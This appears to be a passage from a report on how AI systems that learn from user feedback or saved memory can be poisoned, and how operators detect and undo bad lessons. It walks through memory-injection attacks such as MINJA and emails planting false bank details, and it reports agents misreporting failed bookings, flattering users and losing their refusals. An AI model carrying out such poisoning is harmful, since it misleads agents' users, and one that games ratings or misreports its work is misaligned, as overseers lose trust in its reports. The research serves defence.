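BlenderBot's history supports this for open abuse. Meta ran a separate program alongside the chatbot to detect unsafe messages. Training that program on labelled examples from the public demo raised its score on the demo's conversations from 51 to 98 out of 100. The first figure is low partly because the old program was already filtering messages during the demo, so the unsafe replies in the data were ones it had missed. The improvement didn't extend to abuse in general, as the program's score on an older collection of deliberately difficult messages fell from 86 to 79 after the retraining.

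Williams and colleagues tested the language model GPT-4o-mini as a filter for subtler problems. Before each round of training, it read the conversations that users had liked and rejected any in which the assistant behaved harmfully. The team tried giving it a general instruction, a longer list of principles, and a five-point scale with anything above 2 rejected. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. The filters often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best, and their benefits were not additive when combined.

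In the therapy and political conversations, GPT-4o-mini could tell harmful replies from harmless ones quite well, and it rejected a large share of them. The model being trained still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. If users like 1,000 harmful replies and the filter catches 95% of them, the 50 that get through are the ones that look most harmless, and the model learns to produce more like them. A better filter leaves fewer such examples, but those are harder to recognise.

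A different weakness let the booking assistant learn to talk customers out of their trips. Asking once whether someone really wants to travel is harmless, and a good travel agent might do it. The problem shows only across many conversations, because the assistant raises doubts mainly after a booking has failed, so a filter that reads one conversation at a time can't detect it, however intelligent the filter is.

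GPT-4o-mini was a small, inexpensive model even in 2024, and current models would probably catch much more of what it missed. But a more intelligent model can still lack the facts it needs to judge what users teach it. When Hillel and colleagues taught a model that an invented animal lives in Africa, a reader who had never heard of the animal would have seen nothing wrong with the hostile votes. Similarly, an agent can recognise that an email with a supplier's new bank details is important, but can't verify the details from the text.

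If a model judges the lessons it learns from, training can also change its judgement. Williams and colleagues' models came to justify their own harmful advice, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. An operator can avoid some of this by using a separate judge that doesn't learn from users. But unless it's updated, that judge will keep missing the same kinds of errors, and the learner can drift towards making them. After the first of three rounds of training BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues analysed errors and found that their judge wasn't marking down replies with repeated phrases or missing punctuation. They added simple rules to the judge for the second round.

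### Mistakes that point the same way

BlenderBot improved even though many of its users' ratings were wrong, while GPT-4o got worse after learning from mostly sincere users. This is probably because BlenderBot's users made scattered mistakes that largely cancelled out, while ChatGPT's users tended to err in the same direction. Kearns and Li similarly distinguish random errors from deliberate ones, which are more harmful. Sincere users who prefer flattery can, without coordinating, have the same effect as an attacker who deliberately gives false feedback.

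Ju and colleagues' simulations offer some support for this. One group of trolls gave random labels to 80% of their messages, so about 20% of all labels were wrong, and the error rate without protection was 16%. Another group labelled everything safe. If 10% of the training messages were unsafe, as in the pool they came from, these trolls got only about 5% of all labels wrong. Yet the error rate was 21%. Fewer mistakes did more damage when they all favoured the same answer, though the comparison isn't exact because the second group also sent some more difficult messages.

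Identifying hostile people matters most when there are many of them and they want the same thing. In Ju and colleagues' main test, where half the users were trolls, judging both users and messages recovered 19 of the 23 percentage points that perfect knowledge would have. On BlenderBot's real ratings, removing suspicious users added only 1.3 points to the judge's accuracy. BlenderBot's trolls were mostly amusing themselves, and nobody was paying them to change what it learned. The spammers who used hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" had a common goal and a reason to persist, and a webmail service that ignored who was voting would have done much worse.

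For an agent inside a company, the feedback itself is likely to be a larger problem than who gives it. The company knows who its employees are, and few of them want to sabotage the agent. Suppose the agent writes sales forecasts, and managers approve the optimistic ones more readily. Every manager is sincere, and a second AI that read the forecasts might find each one reasonable, but the agent would still learn to leave out bad news. Comparing last quarter's forecasts with actual sales would reveal this, while checking the managers' identities would not.

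## Agents that remember what they are told

The forecasting agent would need many approvals before it learned to leave out bad news. An agent that keeps notes can learn something false from one email, without any change to its weights.

### From an email to a wrong payment

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds of notes that agents save: facts, records of past tasks and reusable procedures. An office agent might save the date a supplier usually sends invoices, a record of which reminder got a customer to pay, and the steps for closing the monthly accounts. Procedures affect the agent's behaviour most directly, because it loads the steps and carries them out.

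Sometimes a message tells the agent to save something, but agents also save things without being asked. The developer's standing instructions may let the model decide what is important enough to keep. When a conversation grows too long for the model to read at once, the agent may condense it and keep the summary. Some agents also write up a finished task as a procedure for next time. Outsiders can influence what gets saved in all four cases, because the agent reads their emails, web pages and files as it works.

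Before a later task, the agent retrieves some or all of its notes. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT gives the model every saved memory. Other systems look for the memories closest in meaning to the new request, or have a second model choose the relevant ones. In each case, the model receives the notes as text next to the user's request, often with no reliable record of where they came from.

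Suppose that on a Monday, the agent that pays a small company's invoices reads the false email about a supplier's new bank account. It saves the account number in a note, without recording that the only evidence was an unverified email. The following Monday, a genuine invoice arrives from the supplier, and an employee asks the agent to pay the week's bills. The agent searches its memory for the supplier's name, finds the note and sends the money to the attacker. It then records the payment as completed. A month later, the same search returns both the false note and the payment record, which makes the account look well established.

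### How this differs from Tay

If users had changed Tay's shared behaviour, anyone on Twitter could have encountered the result. A false note in an agent's memory affects only the people whose agents use that memory, whether one or many. When fewer people use it, the note does less damage, but there are also fewer people who might notice it.

Tay posted abuse within minutes of people learning the "repeat after me" command. But false bank details stored in an agent's memory do nothing until an invoice arrives, which could take weeks. Like a backdoor, they stay inactive until triggered, but the trigger is an ordinary request from the agent's own user, so the attacker doesn't have to supply it.

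Microsoft could delete Tay's tweets, although people had already copied them. If an agent makes a payment because of a false note in its memory, the company using the agent may not be able to recover the money, but an employee can open the memory and delete the note.

Deleting the original note may not be enough, however, because the system may have copied the instruction into other entries. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted a false instruction in five memory systems and followed it through later tasks. All five wrote new entries containing the instruction or added it to previously harmless entries. With the researchers' strongest attacks, between 37% and 63% of the later sessions that retrieved the instruction drew on at least one of these newer entries.

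### Planting a false memory

In the early research, the attacker had direct access to the agent's memory. *AgentPoison* (2024) describes attacks on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a healthcare agent. With less than 0.1% of the stored records poisoned, the attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average and reduced ordinary performance by less than 1%. The results show that agents strongly follow what they retrieve, but an outsider usually can't write directly to an agent's memory.

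Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed that assumption in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. Their attack, MINJA, requires only that the attacker can ask the agent questions. But it assumes that all users share one memory, where the agent keeps past questions and its own reasoning as examples to follow.

In one test, an attacker wanted a medical agent to look up patient B whenever someone asked about patient A. The attacker asked about patient A and added a false explanation that the records were now under B. The agent repeated this in its reasoning, which it saved to memory. The attacker then repeated the question, shortening the explanation each time. Because the agent was copying its earlier answers, it eventually gave the false reasoning in reply to a normal question, and the memory entry for that exchange looked like any other.

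Across medical, shopping and general-knowledge agents, the method planted 98.2% of the intended records and misled the agent on 76.8% of the victims' questions. Genuine records sometimes weakened the attack. On one hospital database, raising the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 68.9% to 31.1%, but the rate stayed above 80% on a second medical database and a shopping site. Dong and colleagues think the questions on the first database were so alike that genuine records often displaced the attacker's.

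An office agent is at risk from strangers even if it doesn't share its memory with them, because it reads their emails. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) simulated a five-day working week of emails, calendar events and meetings, then sent misleading emails and invitations. In their leading example, an email claims that a colleague has a new address, and the agent later sends a message there. The attacker had no access to the agent itself or its memory. Across 16 scenarios, five memory designs and four language models, the agents stored the attacker's content about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time.

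Pulipaka and colleagues also studied an attacker without direct access, who controlled only a document that an assistant would read. They tested 700 combinations of a document and a false memory on six models released in 2026. Some of the memories were meant to change what the assistant said, and others what it did with tools. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.4 saved 97% of the false memories meant to change its actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%. The software around the model also made a difference. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers ran it in setups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's.

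The researchers then started new conversations without the document. When the user's request was related to the false memory, the full attack, from saving the memory to using it, succeeded in 41% to 74% of the conversation tests and 3% to 66% of the action tests, depending on the model. Sonnet often didn't save the memories, which probably explains the 3%. When the request was unrelated, the success rate never exceeded 5%. The company with the false bank details is still at risk, because the note only has to come up when someone pays that supplier.

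The team also tried some of the attacks on the companies' public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The team had chosen attacks that had already worked in its own tests, so these results confirm that real products are vulnerable but don't give a typical success rate.

How vulnerable an agent is to false memories depends a lot on how readily it saves and retrieves information. Dash and colleagues compared two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, running on the same language model, again using attacks without direct access to the memory. HERMES saves more freely and loads its stored memory into its instructions at the start of each session. OpenClaw consults its memory only when it decides to run a search. HERMES stored 67% of the false memories and OpenClaw 34%. Averaged across the types of attack, about 43% of attacks on HERMES and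 5% of those on OpenClaw both stored a false memory and affected a later session. The gap in storage rates was widest for false information presented as an ordinary fact, which HERMES stored 65% of the time and OpenClaw 8%. The researchers tested only one model, and for tasks such as email they pasted in the hostile text with a label instead of letting the agent fetch it, so rates in real use could differ.

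A well-filled memory gives some protection. In the longest tests by Yang and colleagues, agents did up to 60 tasks across office work, travel, banking and messaging after reading a single poisoned item. When the researchers first loaded about 50 ordinary conversations into memory, the false instruction affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and all five memory systems did better than they had without the conversations. But with one of them, Memora, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs, and an attacker who wants one large payment needs only one success. The ordinary conversations probably helped because the agents retrieved them instead of the false instruction. This would be less likely to happen if the false instruction were the only note about a particular supplier's bank account.

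### Attempts by real companies

Researchers staged all of these attacks themselves, but the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found are evidence that others have started trying similar ones. Over 60 days, its security team examined links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All were real businesses, not criminal groups. The team traced the practice to free tools, including a software package that lets website owners add such a button without writing the code. The tools' promoters compare them to search-engine marketing.

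Clicking the button opens the user's own assistant with a request already typed in. Because the hidden instruction arrives in the user's message, a defence that treats web pages and attachments as untrusted could miss it.

Microsoft counted attempts but didn't report how many assistants saved the preference or whether any customer bought something as a result. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several earlier reports in its own assistant, Copilot. Most assistants let users view and delete saved memories, but Microsoft warns that users may not suspect a problem or know where to look.

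The MITRE catalogue that lists Tay also has an entry for this kind of attack, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*. The entry distinguishes between poisoning an agent's memory and poisoning a "thread", the earlier messages in a single conversation. Poisoning a thread can affect the assistant's later replies in that conversation, but the effect doesn't necessarily carry over to a new one.

### Bad habits without an attacker

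Memory can also make an agent less safe when everyone involved means well. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves by saving what worked. They had a coding agent work through a standard set of software bugs three times and write down useful strategies. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. When given its saved strategies, it refused 54.4%. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because the agent often tried to comply and failed. The result doesn't show whether particular strategies weakened the agent's caution or whether any long passage of coding advice would have done the same.

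Another of their experiments resembles the GPT-4o episode, but without any retraining. A customer-service agent whose records include high ratings after refunds starts offering refunds to people who haven't asked for one. In a medical version, reassuring answers had earned good ratings, and the agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. The researchers tested leading models of 2025 on 40 such cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. More than 60% of the time, the models chose what had been rated well over what the user or business needed. The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the figure depends on how tempting they made the shortcut. They saw similar behaviour when agents built up their own histories in simulated conversations.

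Some agents save programs as well as notes. In tests by Shao and colleagues, agents built on models such as GPT-4o wrote and reused tools with possible security flaws over 76% of the time, and they failed to reject malicious tools from the internet nearly 93% of the time. The researchers also tested models that trained themselves by changing their weights. After such training, one computer-using agent no longer avoided phishing sites, which trick people into giving up passwords.

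HERMES can turn finished tasks into procedures and later revise them, so deliberate poisoning could combine with such bad habits. Dash and colleagues planted a harmful step in 58% of their attempts to corrupt a procedure, and 62% of the corrupted procedures affected a later session. They argue that the agent's own revisions would then make the step harder to remove, because the agent treats any step that ran without an error as sound and builds on it. This is plausible, but their experiments measured only whether the step was saved and used.

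### Checking a note before saving it

Dash and colleagues recommend recording where each memory came from, so that an agent can give less weight to a stranger's email than to its user's own words. They argue for this without testing it. Torres and colleagues did build such a defence, and one version uses simple arithmetic. A language model scores each possible memory from 0 to 1 for usefulness (*u*), reliability (*r*), how well it can identify the source (*o*), and how much the memory resembles an instruction (*t*). The agent saves it only if

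0.6*u* + 0.4*r* > 0.4 and *t*(1 − *o*) < 0.6

A direct instruction has *t* = 1, and an email from an unfamiliar outsider has *o* = 0.2. The second score is then 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the agent rejects the instruction. But contact information has *t* = 0.1, so if the model puts the supplier's bank details in that category, the second score is only 0.08. If the model also rates the details as essential (*u* = 1) but completely unreliable (*r* = 0), the first score is 0.6, and the agent saves them even if they are false.

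A stricter version rejects anything that seems likely to redirect messages or permit unauthorised actions, and a separate check screens memories again when the agent retrieves them. Torres and colleagues report that their defences greatly reduced the attacks' success with little loss of usefulness. But a rule strict enough to reject the false change to bank details might also reject a real one, since the two look the same.

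Developers can also instruct a model not to save memories from outside content, or put markers around that content so the model can recognise it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested both defences, then let the attacker adapt to each. The table shows the percentage of false memories about conversation that four of their models saved.

| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
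| None | 99.4 | 99.8 | 64.2 | 95.0 |
| Simple instruction | 96.8 | 94.6 | 21.0 | 86.6 |
| Automatically refined instruction | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| The same, after the attacker adapted | 2.6 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| Markers and a strict reminder | 69.6 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| The same, after the attacker adapted | 84.0 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

No defence worked well on every model. The refined instruction seemed to protect Kimi until the attacker changed his wording. The markers kept working on Kimi but did little for GPT-5.4. The models still reliably saved memories when users directly asked them to, but that check doesn't cover useful facts in documents, such as a real change of address. The defences could also stop an agent from learning those facts.

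Filters that look for prompt injection have a similar weakness. The best of the four that Dash and colleagues tried caught 68% of memory attacks, including 84% of the more explicit ones but only 43% of those disguised as ordinary information. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs, while another filter flagged 53%. Retraining or adapting the filters for memory attacks didn't solve this. Dong and colleagues found that a check written for their medical agents caught 131 of 135 attacks on one database but none on the shopping agent. A general check worked on more agents, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions on the same database.

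### Approval, separate memories and expiry

An agent could ask its user before saving anything. This would help most if the user saw the exact note and its source, but people who approve dozens of notes a day may stop reading them. Attackers can also exploit approval given in conversation. Dash and colleagues tested an attack in which the hostile text contains an instruction to save a memory once the user gives an ordinary positive reply, which the user might do for unrelated reasons. OpenClaw stored 68% of these memories, compared with 18% when the instruction had no such condition. It then used them less often, so the share of attacks that affected a later session hardly changed (9%, compared with 8%). On HERMES, that share rose from 37% to 70%. These tests didn't involve a separate approval screen, which should be harder to exploit.

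Giving each user a separate memory blocks MINJA in its basic form, because an attacker's questions no longer reach other users' agents. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could still hijack a victim's account, though they didn't test this. Separate memories don't help against the misleading email, which goes straight to the victim's agent. They also make agents less useful to honest users, because one employee's agent can't learn from another employee's corrections.

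Letting old notes expire limits how long a false one can do harm. Yang and colleagues found that even without deliberate expiry, the poisoned instruction affected fewer tasks over time in four of the five systems. In the fifth, Letta, it still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, probably because Letta keeps some memories permanently in the model's context. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can get around expiry by acting shortly before the victim does. In the invoice example, the payment came a week after the email. An expiry period short enough to prevent that payment would also make the agent forget its genuine suppliers' details between monthly invoices.

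## Whether bad learning is noticed and undone in time

The damage from a false lesson depends on how many copies of an agent share it, how fast they act, and how long it goes unnoticed. Multiplying the three gives a rough measure of exposure:

actions exposed = copies × actions per hour × hours until someone stops them

Suppose a company installs a bad update on all 10,000 copies of an agent, each taking 20 actions an hour. If staff need 16 hours to stop them, about as long as Tay ran, the agents will have taken 3.2 million actions. If the company first tries the update on 100 copies for 24 hours, those copies will take only 48,000 actions.

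Most of those actions would be harmless, because a false lesson about one supplier matters only when an agent deals with that supplier. If the lesson causes one bad action in 10,000, the full release leads to about 320 bad actions and the trial to about five. The trial is over 99% likely to include at least one, though somebody still has to recognise it. If the lesson causes one bad action in 100,000, the full release leads to 32, and the trial has a 62% chance of including none.

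Real faults can be harder to catch because they don't occur at random. A one-day trial in the middle of the month won't catch an agent that misbehaves only when closing the monthly accounts. A trial can also miss the people who bring out the fault, who made up only 2% of users in the therapy experiment by Williams and colleagues. If each of the 100 trial copies served one person, there would be a 13% chance that the trial included none of them.

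The company also has to keep the trial copies apart from the rest, because agents that can message each other could pass on a false lesson without sharing weights or memory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, 1,200 agents worked together through a message board and sent each other more than 70,000 messages.

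### How long faults took to surface

Tay's abusive posts were public, so thousands of strangers could see them and complain within hours. GPT-4o's flattery took longer to recognise because it happened in private conversations. OpenAI finished restoring the old version about five days after it began releasing the update. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports widespread complaints from users, including that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and hadn't announced it, so users had little warning. If the fault had affected only one user in fifty, each complaint could have looked like an isolated mistake.

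By monitoring Composer's behaviour, Cursor noticed that the model was habitually asking questions instead of editing. Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live use makes such faults easier to find. They say a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving", so each attempt to cheat reveals a fault, as a bug report would.

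This is convincing for faults that annoy people. But users don't complain about what they can't see, such as the failed bookings that Williams and colleagues' assistant reported as successful. A programmer might also overlook a missing security check, like the one Hillel and colleagues trained a model to leave out, and keep the code because it appears to work. Cursor treats edits that stay in the code as a sign of improvement.

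Users may also start to check agents' work less often. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and get feedback every few hours or less often. At 20 actions an hour, an agent that reports back after eight hours has taken 160 actions before the user checks any of them. The feedback should be clearer, because the user will be judging a finished job, but it will come too late to prevent the earlier actions.

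A backdoor can go unnoticed indefinitely because the attacker decides when to use the trigger, and until then the model can pass every test and satisfy every customer. Safety training may not remove it either. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Hubinger and others in which backdoors persisted through standard safety training.

### Products trained on live use

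Cursor gives the clearest public account of a product whose model weights change while people use it. Each five-hour training cycle for its Composer model begins with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. The rewards based on users' responses are noisy, so Jackson and colleagues at Cursor need large batches to see any progress. Cursor releases the new version only if its tests, including its own coding benchmark, CursorBench, show no significant decline.

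Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. That would limit how far a bad lesson could spread, but fewer people could notice it. A small group inside the organisation would also supply a larger share of the training data.

xAI's chatbot Grok may already be learning in a similar way at longer intervals. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a post on an accessory seller's blog, says that Grok 4.20 updates every week based on real-world use. Aigazine describes a cycle in which xAI gathers user feedback, adapts the model, and compares versions on users before each release. These secondhand accounts are weak evidence, and "adapts" could mean anything from retraining the weights to editing the instructions. If Grok does retrain on its users' feedback, it is an important exception to Lawfare's statement that no lab has released a general-purpose model that updates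 itself from everyday use.

Other large developers have mostly described live learning as still to come. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. But after the Hugging Face attack that July, Pathways AI still described agents as learning only through stored text and the software around the model. It presented a worker whose weights update every night as a vision of the future.

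Google has proposed a design called Nested Learning, in which some parts of a network change quickly and the deepest layers stay mostly fixed. An operator might be able to undo bad lessons more easily by resetting the fast-changing parts and keeping the rest. But in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, who oversees the company's open AI work, says "modern AI relies on static weights to build trust". He warns that a model that keeps learning could behave differently from one user to the next. That would make faults harder to investigate, because staff might not be able to reproduce what a customer saw.

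### What a rollback can restore

Rollback works well when staff notice a fault quickly and know which update caused it. OpenAI knew which version of GPT-4o came before the one that flattered users, but still took about 24 hours to restore the earlier version everywhere without causing new problems.

Frequent updates make a system harder to roll back. If a system updates every five hours and staff notice a fault after ten days, they have 48 versions to consider. They can find the first bad version in about six tests by testing the middle version, discarding the half that can't contain the start of the fault, and repeating. This requires copies of the old versions and a test that reliably shows the fault. Gradual poisoning may leave no clear first bad version, and nobody can test for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. If an attacker waits six months to use the backdoor, the last clean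 version could be nearly 900 updates old.

Going back that far would also discard everything useful the system had learned since. The operator could try to recover it by removing the bad data and retraining the old version on the rest. *RapidUn* (2025) treats a similar procedure as a strong standard for judging lighter methods, though one that takes a lot of computation. Retraining would be especially awkward for Composer, because the saved interactions would come from later versions than the one being retrained. Jackson and colleagues warn that such data makes training harder and more likely to push a behaviour too far.

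If the same accounts keep sending the same false ratings after a rollback, the system will learn the same behavior again. Restoring old weights also doesn't delete false notes from an agent's memory or recover a payment the agent has already made.

### Removing poison from the weights

With some simple learners, operators can exactly undo the effect of bad training examples. In the SpamBayes example, 101 attack emails raised the score of a supplier's name from 0 to 0.91. If the office finds those emails, it can subtract them from the filter's counts, and the score returns to exactly 0. Examples can't be subtracted this way from a neural network, because each one slightly changes many weights and later updates build on those changes.

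Researchers have looked for ways to remove the effect of particular examples without retraining the whole model, an approach called machine unlearning. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods on an image classifier and GPT-2, a small language model with 355 million parameters. The conditions were generous, since each method received every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing power used in the original training.

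None of the eight methods consistently matched retraining without the poisoned data. In one test, 1,250 poisoned images out of 50,000 had reduced the classifier's accuracy to about 70%. Retraining without them raised it to 89%, and continuing to train on the clean images raised it to 87%. But retraining only the last layers from scratch lowered it to 43%, and a method that reverses the updates from the poisoned images made the classifier no better than random guessing.

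Continuing to train on clean data usually failed to undo attacks aimed at particular images, even when overall accuracy recovered. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons. Poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary ones, so undoing the change takes more training. Poisoned examples also seem to move the weights in directions that clean examples don't affect. They found support for both explanations, but only in much simpler models. The second would help explain why adding clean data did so little against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted.

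An operator may also think that unlearning worked when it didn't. A common check is whether someone can still tell that an example was in the training data, and most of the methods did well on it. Pawelczyk and colleagues used a more sensitive test, in which they added faint random noise to some of the training examples and kept a record of it. After unlearning, that noise still correlated with the model's sensitivity to small changes in those examples, which showed that the model retained traces of data that was supposed to have been removed.

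An operator will rarely find every poisoned example, which is a serious problem for the usual remedy of deleting suspicious data and retraining. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) manipulated 1% of the training images for a classifier and found that even retraining failed when they had identified 80% of the manipulated images. In a collection of 50,000 images, 1% would be 500, so finding 400 would leave 100 that can teach the model the same fault again.

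One method removed a backdoor by weakening the weights most closely tied to the known bad examples, even though Goel and colleagues had identified only 10% of the poisoned data. But it significantly reduced the model's overall accuracy, and it failed completely when the manipulation had taught the model to confuse two classes, such as cats and dogs. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved the method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. *MUBox* (2025) found that success still varied significantly with the type of attack, even when the operator knew which data were poisoned.

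Later work on language models is somewhat more encouraging. Bouger and colleagues studied eight backdoors in models from three families, each with a trigger of three unusual words. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on text in which the trigger appeared but nothing unusual followed. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. The same amount of training on text without triggers had no such effect.

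The benefit didn't extend to every backdoor. Two that made the model print a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of the others. Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant and then remove their own backdoors, hoping this also removes any that an attacker has planted. *BackFlush* (2026) reports a similar effect. The approach could reduce the danger, but a developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't easily confirm that it worked. Bouger and colleagues also tested only backdoors that change the text a model writes, and the method might not work the same way on one that makes an agent send money.

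### Will companies keep the checks?

These difficulties give companies a reason to keep weights frozen and to test each new version slowly. An embarrassing failure can also make a company more careful, at least for a while. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over behavioural problems even when the measurements look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

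Companies may also not need to update a model's weights. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes this view before arguing against it. On this view, a new employee may take six months to become productive, but a model with a large enough context window (the amount of text it can read at once) could have six months of work in front of it. The company could then correct a bad lesson by editing the text.

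Patel thinks this won't be enough, because no company can keep adding to the text forever. He also argues that a model can't practise some skills, such as winning court cases or building a business, in a simulator. Those take months in the real world, and nobody can replay them thousands of times to find out what worked. He estimates that 30% to 50% of a lab's computing power goes to serving users, and that work currently does little to improve the model. A company that learned from it could gain a large advantage.

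Patel's examples also suggest that live learning would be most dangerous in the jobs where it would be most valuable, because mistakes in those jobs may take longest to appear. If it takes months to find out whether a legal strategy worked, it will take at least as long to find out that an agent has learned a bad one. By then, the agent may have used it in many other cases.

Competition could push companies to cut back on checks even if they all want to be careful. A 24-hour trial takes nearly as long as five of Cursor's cycles. If Cursor ran one for every version, it would learn more slowly, and from older data, than a competitor that didn't. It could instead train new versions quickly with a small group of users and release one to everyone else each week, after longer tests. But it would then have to discard most feedback from its other users or train on their reactions to an outdated version.

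The pressure to skip long trials will probably be strongest where mistakes do little harm and users notice them quickly. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion in a second, so Cursor loses little by releasing an imperfect version. A company whose agent pays invoices has more reason to insist on a long trial, because it bears the loss if the agent has learned something false. But a customer can't easily tell how thoroughly a seller tested last night's update. If two agents seem equally reliable, the customer may choose the one that improves faster without knowing that its seller skipped the trial.
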